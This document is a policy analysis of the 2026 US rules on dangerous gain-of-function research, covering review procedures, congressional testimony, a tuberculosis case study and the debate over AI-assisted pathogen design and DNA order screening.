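Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must attest in writing whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF research. The institution must attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. A designated official then certifies the application. The new policy requires these steps for every life sciences application, including those that will not be funded.

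If the work may qualify as either type, the investigator and the institution's IRE submit an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the application. If the agency is considering funding potential DGOF research, the investigator and IRE prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan for the independent third-party review body (ITPRB).

The ITPRB is a single board for the whole government. Its members will be officials and outside experts without conflicts of interest, in fields ranging from microbiology and biosafety to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for expedited reviews during a declared emergency or for work critical to national security. The agency then decides whether to fund the project. The policy does not state whether an agency may fund a project that the board has advised against.

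Investigators will presumably report no DGOF concern in most attestations. The ITPRB "may" audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the board could audit very few. A deliberately false attestation can lead to the loss of the institution's federal research funding and a ban of up to five years.

Investigators must also keep checking their work after an award. If a project may have become DGOF research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency and their institution within 24 hours. The same penalties apply if they fail to do this or fail to recognize unexpected DGOF research. An investigator could therefore be penalized for an honest misjudgment, though agencies may choose not to impose penalties in such cases.

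The funding ban does not cover privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must identify any DGOF or potential DGOF research they do with other funds and report it each year to their main federal funder. They do not have to stop this research, and according to the policy, a complete ban would need legislation. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, but failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

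The public will get less information than Trump's order seemed to require. The order called for a public source of information about covered research programs, including suspended awards where the law allowed. The 2026 policy instead requires an annual public report on the ITPRB's recommendations. Reports on privately funded work go to the government and may be treated as confidential business information.

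### Research abroad

Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or any conducted outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. This ban applies even to harmless research, whereas the order required agencies to end only DGOF research in those countries and other work that could pose a threat. The ban also covers research done only on computers, which the policy otherwise excludes, and funding to build or renovate high-containment laboratories.

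The policy is more lenient than the order toward other countries with inadequate oversight. Trump had told agencies to end risky research there, but they may now fund some of it after assessing the threat and the foreign institution's ability to oversee the work. The ban on DGOF research applies everywhere.

### Implementation as of December 2026

Federal agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the ITPRB. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research and development center, an organization that an outside contractor runs for the government, will administer the board to preserve its independence. ASPR promised details later. No public notice appears to show that the board exists, who its members are or which center will run it.

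The deadline for agency guidance is less clear. One part of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice NIH published with the policy, uses the 120-day figure for both NIH and HHS. Neither NIH nor any other agency appears to have published guidance by early December, so NIH seems to have missed its own deadline even if the longer one applies to departments.

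The director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries also had until 17 November to draw up a list of entities of concern. They need to publish it only "as appropriate", so they could have met the deadline without releasing the whole list.

Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint an IRE and an official contact, start annual training and adopt procedures for identifying DGOF research. The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need an IRE. One passage requires one only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential, while the timetable requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences money. Agency guidance could settle the question, but by early December 2026 institutions had only six weeks left before the deadline.

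Many of the same institutions may soon have to change their general biosafety rules too. In August 2026 NIH proposed a separate policy that would cover all biohazards and replace its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA, which date back almost 50 years. The comment period for the draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), closed on 19 October.

The pause that began in 2025 remains in place. Under the 2026 policy, it ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page confirms that flagged projects must wait for the agency's own requirements. These projects will not restart automatically when the pause ends, because NIH plans to process them under the new rules. If the ITPRB had opened in early December and taken its full 90 days, a project suspended in mid-2025 might have waited until March 2027 for a recommendation.

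## The dispute over scope, reviewers and artificial intelligence

On 11 July 2024, two months after OSTP issued the May 2024 policy, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs questioned four specialists about it. The committee's transcript, *Risky Research* (2025), shows broad agreement that the government should oversee dangerous pathogen research. The witnesses disagreed about how much research to cover and who should judge it, and those disagreements continued after the 2026 policy came out. A newer question is whether oversight should extend to biological design done only on computers.

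### How much research to cover

Two of the four witnesses, Carrie Wolinetz and Parker, supported the wider scope of the May 2024 policy. Wolinetz was a former head of science policy at NIH and had also worked at OSTP. In *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz (2024) argued that the old list of fifteen agents had encouraged "checkbox compliance", because anyone working with a different pathogen could ignore the rules. She also welcomed the attention to diseases of animals and plants. Parker approved of the Category 2 test because it depended on what an experiment might produce, whatever pathogen it started with.

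University and biosafety groups such as COGR and ABSA International seem to have worried less about the scope than about the extra screening it would require. Parker told the senators that the vast majority of university research on hazardous pathogens would fall outside the policy, but universities would still have to check many projects to find the few that qualify. Parker thought the government could pay for the screening by redirecting money it already spent on research. The Federal Select Agent Program cost $26.5 million in 2016, when NIAID had $4.7 billion for research.

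Robert Redfield, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2018 to 2021, wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function research until the public, and not only scientists, had debated its value. He said he might have supported such work twenty years earlier as a way to get a head start on vaccines. But he thought the head start was worth much less now that scientists can develop vaccines and drugs within weeks or months, and he knew of no vaccine or advanced treatment that had come from the research. Parker was also skeptical, and thought a vaccine candidate based on a laboratory-made virus would probably go no further than basic research unless a natural virus evolved in exactly the same way.

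Wolinetz defended the research by pointing out that scientists often have to modify a virus before it will cause a disease in laboratory animals that resembles the human one. They need those animals to develop drugs and vaccines, and they cannot always predict what else the change will do. She also warned that not doing research carries a risk that people easily overlook, because viruses such as H5N1 keep evolving in nature whether or not anyone studies them. Her argument is a good reason not to ban every experiment that might strengthen a pathogen, but it is a weaker defense of experiments meant to make a virus more contagious, which were Redfield's main concern.

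Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the danger to national security came overwhelmingly from agents that spread efficiently, which account for a tiny fraction of biomedical research. He thought the government regulated that fraction far too little and much of the rest too much. He pointed out that the 1918 influenza virus is not in the top tier of select agents, although some pathogens that could never cause a pandemic are. By this reasoning, Category 2 was the valuable part of the May 2024 policy and the longer list in Category 1 mostly added paperwork, though Esvelt did not say so.

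Esvelt, Parker and Wolinetz all noted that the policy did little about privately funded research. Esvelt wanted to regulate all such research in the United States, whereas Wolinetz worried more about laboratories abroad. The 2026 policy still does little about privately funded research.

That policy drew criticism even from people who had wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has argued for tighter government control of risky pathogen research. He thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies implement it, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on" infectious disease research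 of all kinds.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting down this research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and better training instead (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens*, Infection Control Today, 2026).

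Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* on the day of its release. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quoted his argument that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they assess risk. The U.S. Government text also states that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. That assurance does not fully address the microbiologists' objections, because basic research on how a pathogen works may come years before any product.

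Gronvall's claim about intent is hard to prove, but the policy could have a chilling effect regardless of intent. Given the penalties for overlooking DGOF research and the undefined threshold of "substantial" risk, a cautious researcher might choose another subject.

### A tuberculosis study under three sets of rules

The May 2024 policy would not have required special review of a university's federally funded study of how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. Greater resistance to treatment was one of the nine Category 1 outcomes, but a footnote excluded the bacterium from the list of agents. Category 2 would not normally have covered the study either, because drug resistance was not one of its four outcomes. The university could still have reviewed the project voluntarily.

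The 2025 order could apply to any agent, so NIH might well have suspended the study along with the tuberculosis awards it halted that summer.

Under the 2026 policy, resistance to treatment is again a listed outcome, and the result depends on whether the study could have "significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, and an escaped laboratory strain that resisted an important drug would be harder to treat. But resistant strains already infect many people, and other drugs might still work against the laboratory strain. The research could also lead to better treatments, and reviewers are supposed to weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

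The study needs no outside review if the reviewers decide that serious consequences are implausible, but it may be ineligible for federal money if they decide otherwise. Research that "seeks" a listed outcome and could have such consequences is DGOF research, so a study designed to produce resistance would probably not qualify for the intermediate class that the ITPRB can clear. Lipsitch described the same range of outcomes, from no extra scrutiny to a ban.

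With the 2024 list, the tuberculosis researcher could at least tell in advance whether the policy covered the work. Wolinetz objects to lists because they are slow to include new threats. The 2026 policy avoids that problem, but researchers must wait for agency guidance, or for the first decisions, to learn whether it covers their work.

### Who should judge

The harshest criticism of the May 2024 policy was about who would apply it. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls, called the policy a step backward in its appeal *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, saying it let the scientists and institutions engineering more dangerous viruses regulate themselves. Redfield described the policy as "sort of a passive volunteer program".

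The charge is partly right. The process started with the investigator, though the university and the government would both have reviewed any project the investigator flagged. Agencies could ask about unflagged projects, but the policy did not require them to look for any. Parker found it unclear whether universities or agencies would catch such a project, and he saw no plan for auditing them. The problem was probably worse for Category 2. An official could compare a proposal with the Category 1 list of agents, but spotting an unreported Category 2 project meant judging what the experiment might produce.

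The 2017 framework had already shown how this could fail. Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, noted that the HHS review group could examine only what others sent it. The group never saw the NIH-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, which Paul believes may have caused the pandemic. Wolinetz, a former member of the group, testified that NIAID, the institute that funded the research, would have decided whether to refer it.

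Esvelt and Paul also argued that people who award or receive research money have a conflict of interest and should not judge how dangerous the research is. Esvelt said that even the NSABB reports to a department whose research it is supposed to oversee, and that the department can ignore its advice or dismiss its members. Parker wanted Congress to create an independent authority. He cited the United Kingdom, which gives biosafety oversight to a department that neither funds life sciences research nor manages laboratories. Wolinetz was more cautious. She stressed that reviewers need enough expertise to understand the work and warned that rigid rules could slow the response to a new disease, but she was open to involving independent reviewers earlier.

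The day before the hearing, Paul had introduced S. 4667, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), which would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board with the power to block federal funding. The bill did not become law in that Congress. The ITPRB, which OSTP ordered agencies to set up two years later, is a weaker version of the same idea.

| | Board proposed in S. 4667 | ITPRB |
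|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | White House policy |
| Members | Nine people whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no federal employment in the previous three years | Federal officials and outside experts |
| Power | Binding decision | Recommendation to the funding agency |
| Starting point | Applicant's attestation, under penalty of perjury | Applicant's attestation |
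| Check on unreported work | Agency certifies each attestation and notifies the board before every life sciences award | Agency reviews attestations, and the board may audit up to 25% of the negative ones |
| Longest funding ban for a false attestation | Permanent | Five years |

The proposed board would have been much more independent, and no agency could have overruled it. Paul's bill was more permissive than the 2026 policy in one respect, because it banned no research outright and left each decision to the board.

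Both systems rely on self-reporting, because each begins with the applicant's own statement. The bill had the stronger safeguard, because the board would have received notice of every life sciences award at least 30 days in advance. The board would have needed a large staff to read those notices closely.

The 2026 policy answers part of Parker's objection. Agencies must now review the attestations for all proposals and identify any covered research that applicants missed, whereas the 2024 policy only allowed them to ask. But the officials who make this check work for the agency that may fund the project. The funding agencies also set up the ITPRB and keep the final decision. Esvelt wanted oversight to sit outside the chain of funding in both directions, and by that standard the new board is only partly independent.

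Some critics doubt that another board is necessary. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, told Infection Control Today that the government should first explain what gap the board would fill and who would choose its members. Parker had identified the gap in 2024, pointing out that agencies were judging research they also funded. No one has yet said publicly who would choose the members.

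### Research done only on computers

Neither policy requires review of most *in silico* research (research done only on computers). Section 6.2.2 of the U.S. Government policy of May 2024 encouraged institutions to oversee work that could produce computer models, including AI models, that directly enable someone to design a PEPP or a new agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the benefits against the risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and plan how to share the results and data. This oversight was voluntary, regardless of who funded the research.

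The 2026 policy applies when researchers propose to make or modify a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit the design work, even for new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern. It also omits the 2024 policy's encouragement of voluntary oversight. Instead, OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Nextgov described the group as an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to review or stop a project and sets no deadline for it to meet or report. The ITPRB may not provide that oversight either. Esvelt had wanted machine learning experts on an independent board, but the fields that the policy lists for the ITPRB include cybersecurity and not AI, though the board can add others.

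In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave OSTP, the NSC and OPPR 540 days, until April 2026, to write guidance on in silico research. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office and soon afterward ordered a review of actions taken under it. It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. The guidance does not seem to have appeared. The 2026 policy, released three months after the deadline, does not mention any, and OPPR had lost all its staff by the middle of 2025.

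The case for overseeing design is that nobody can take back information after its release. Esvelt's example was the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which federal researchers published in 2005. Synthetic DNA cost about a thousand times more then, and hardly anyone could have used it to make an infectious virus. By 2024, he estimated, thousands of people had the skill. A design for a new pathogen, or a model that produces such designs, could become more dangerous over time in the same way. Wolinetz thought that AI would also make rules based on particular pathogens obsolete sooner. The Trump administration shares some of this concern and warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens.

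Restricting computer work has a drawback, however, because it is often safer than experiments. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen suggested that modeling could reduce the need for some risky experiments. Wolinetz agreed that it might, but said the tools were not yet good at predicting a virus's behavior from its genome. AI has improved greatly since then.

A designed pathogen cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, which is the main argument for focusing on the companies that sell synthetic DNA. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team tested 38 of these companies by ordering DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. The buyer used a false name and claimed to work for an organization that did no laboratory biology. Esvelt told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that 36 of the companies shipped it and that nobody had broken any law. He added that the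 industry's association had asked Congress for regulation because its members had no official way to learn which customers were legitimate.

Like the research policies, the White House's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders relied on federal funding. Under it, scientists with federal money were to buy from companies that screen their orders and customers. Parker urged Congress to put the framework's provisions into law. The 2025 order called for a new or revised version, but in June 2026 technology executives and scientists were still calling on lawmakers to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed their open letter. The signers warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people who want biological weapons from getting them. Altman and Amodei run companies that a rule on design tools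 might restrict, so a rule for DNA sellers suits them better. But Esvelt and the DNA industry had asked for the same requirements two years earlier.

Screening could miss an agent designed by an AI model, because companies mainly look for sequences that resemble known threats and the new agent might not resemble any of them. Someone reviewing the design work would be more likely to notice, so there would be a case for overseeing the most capable design tools even if screening were mandatory.
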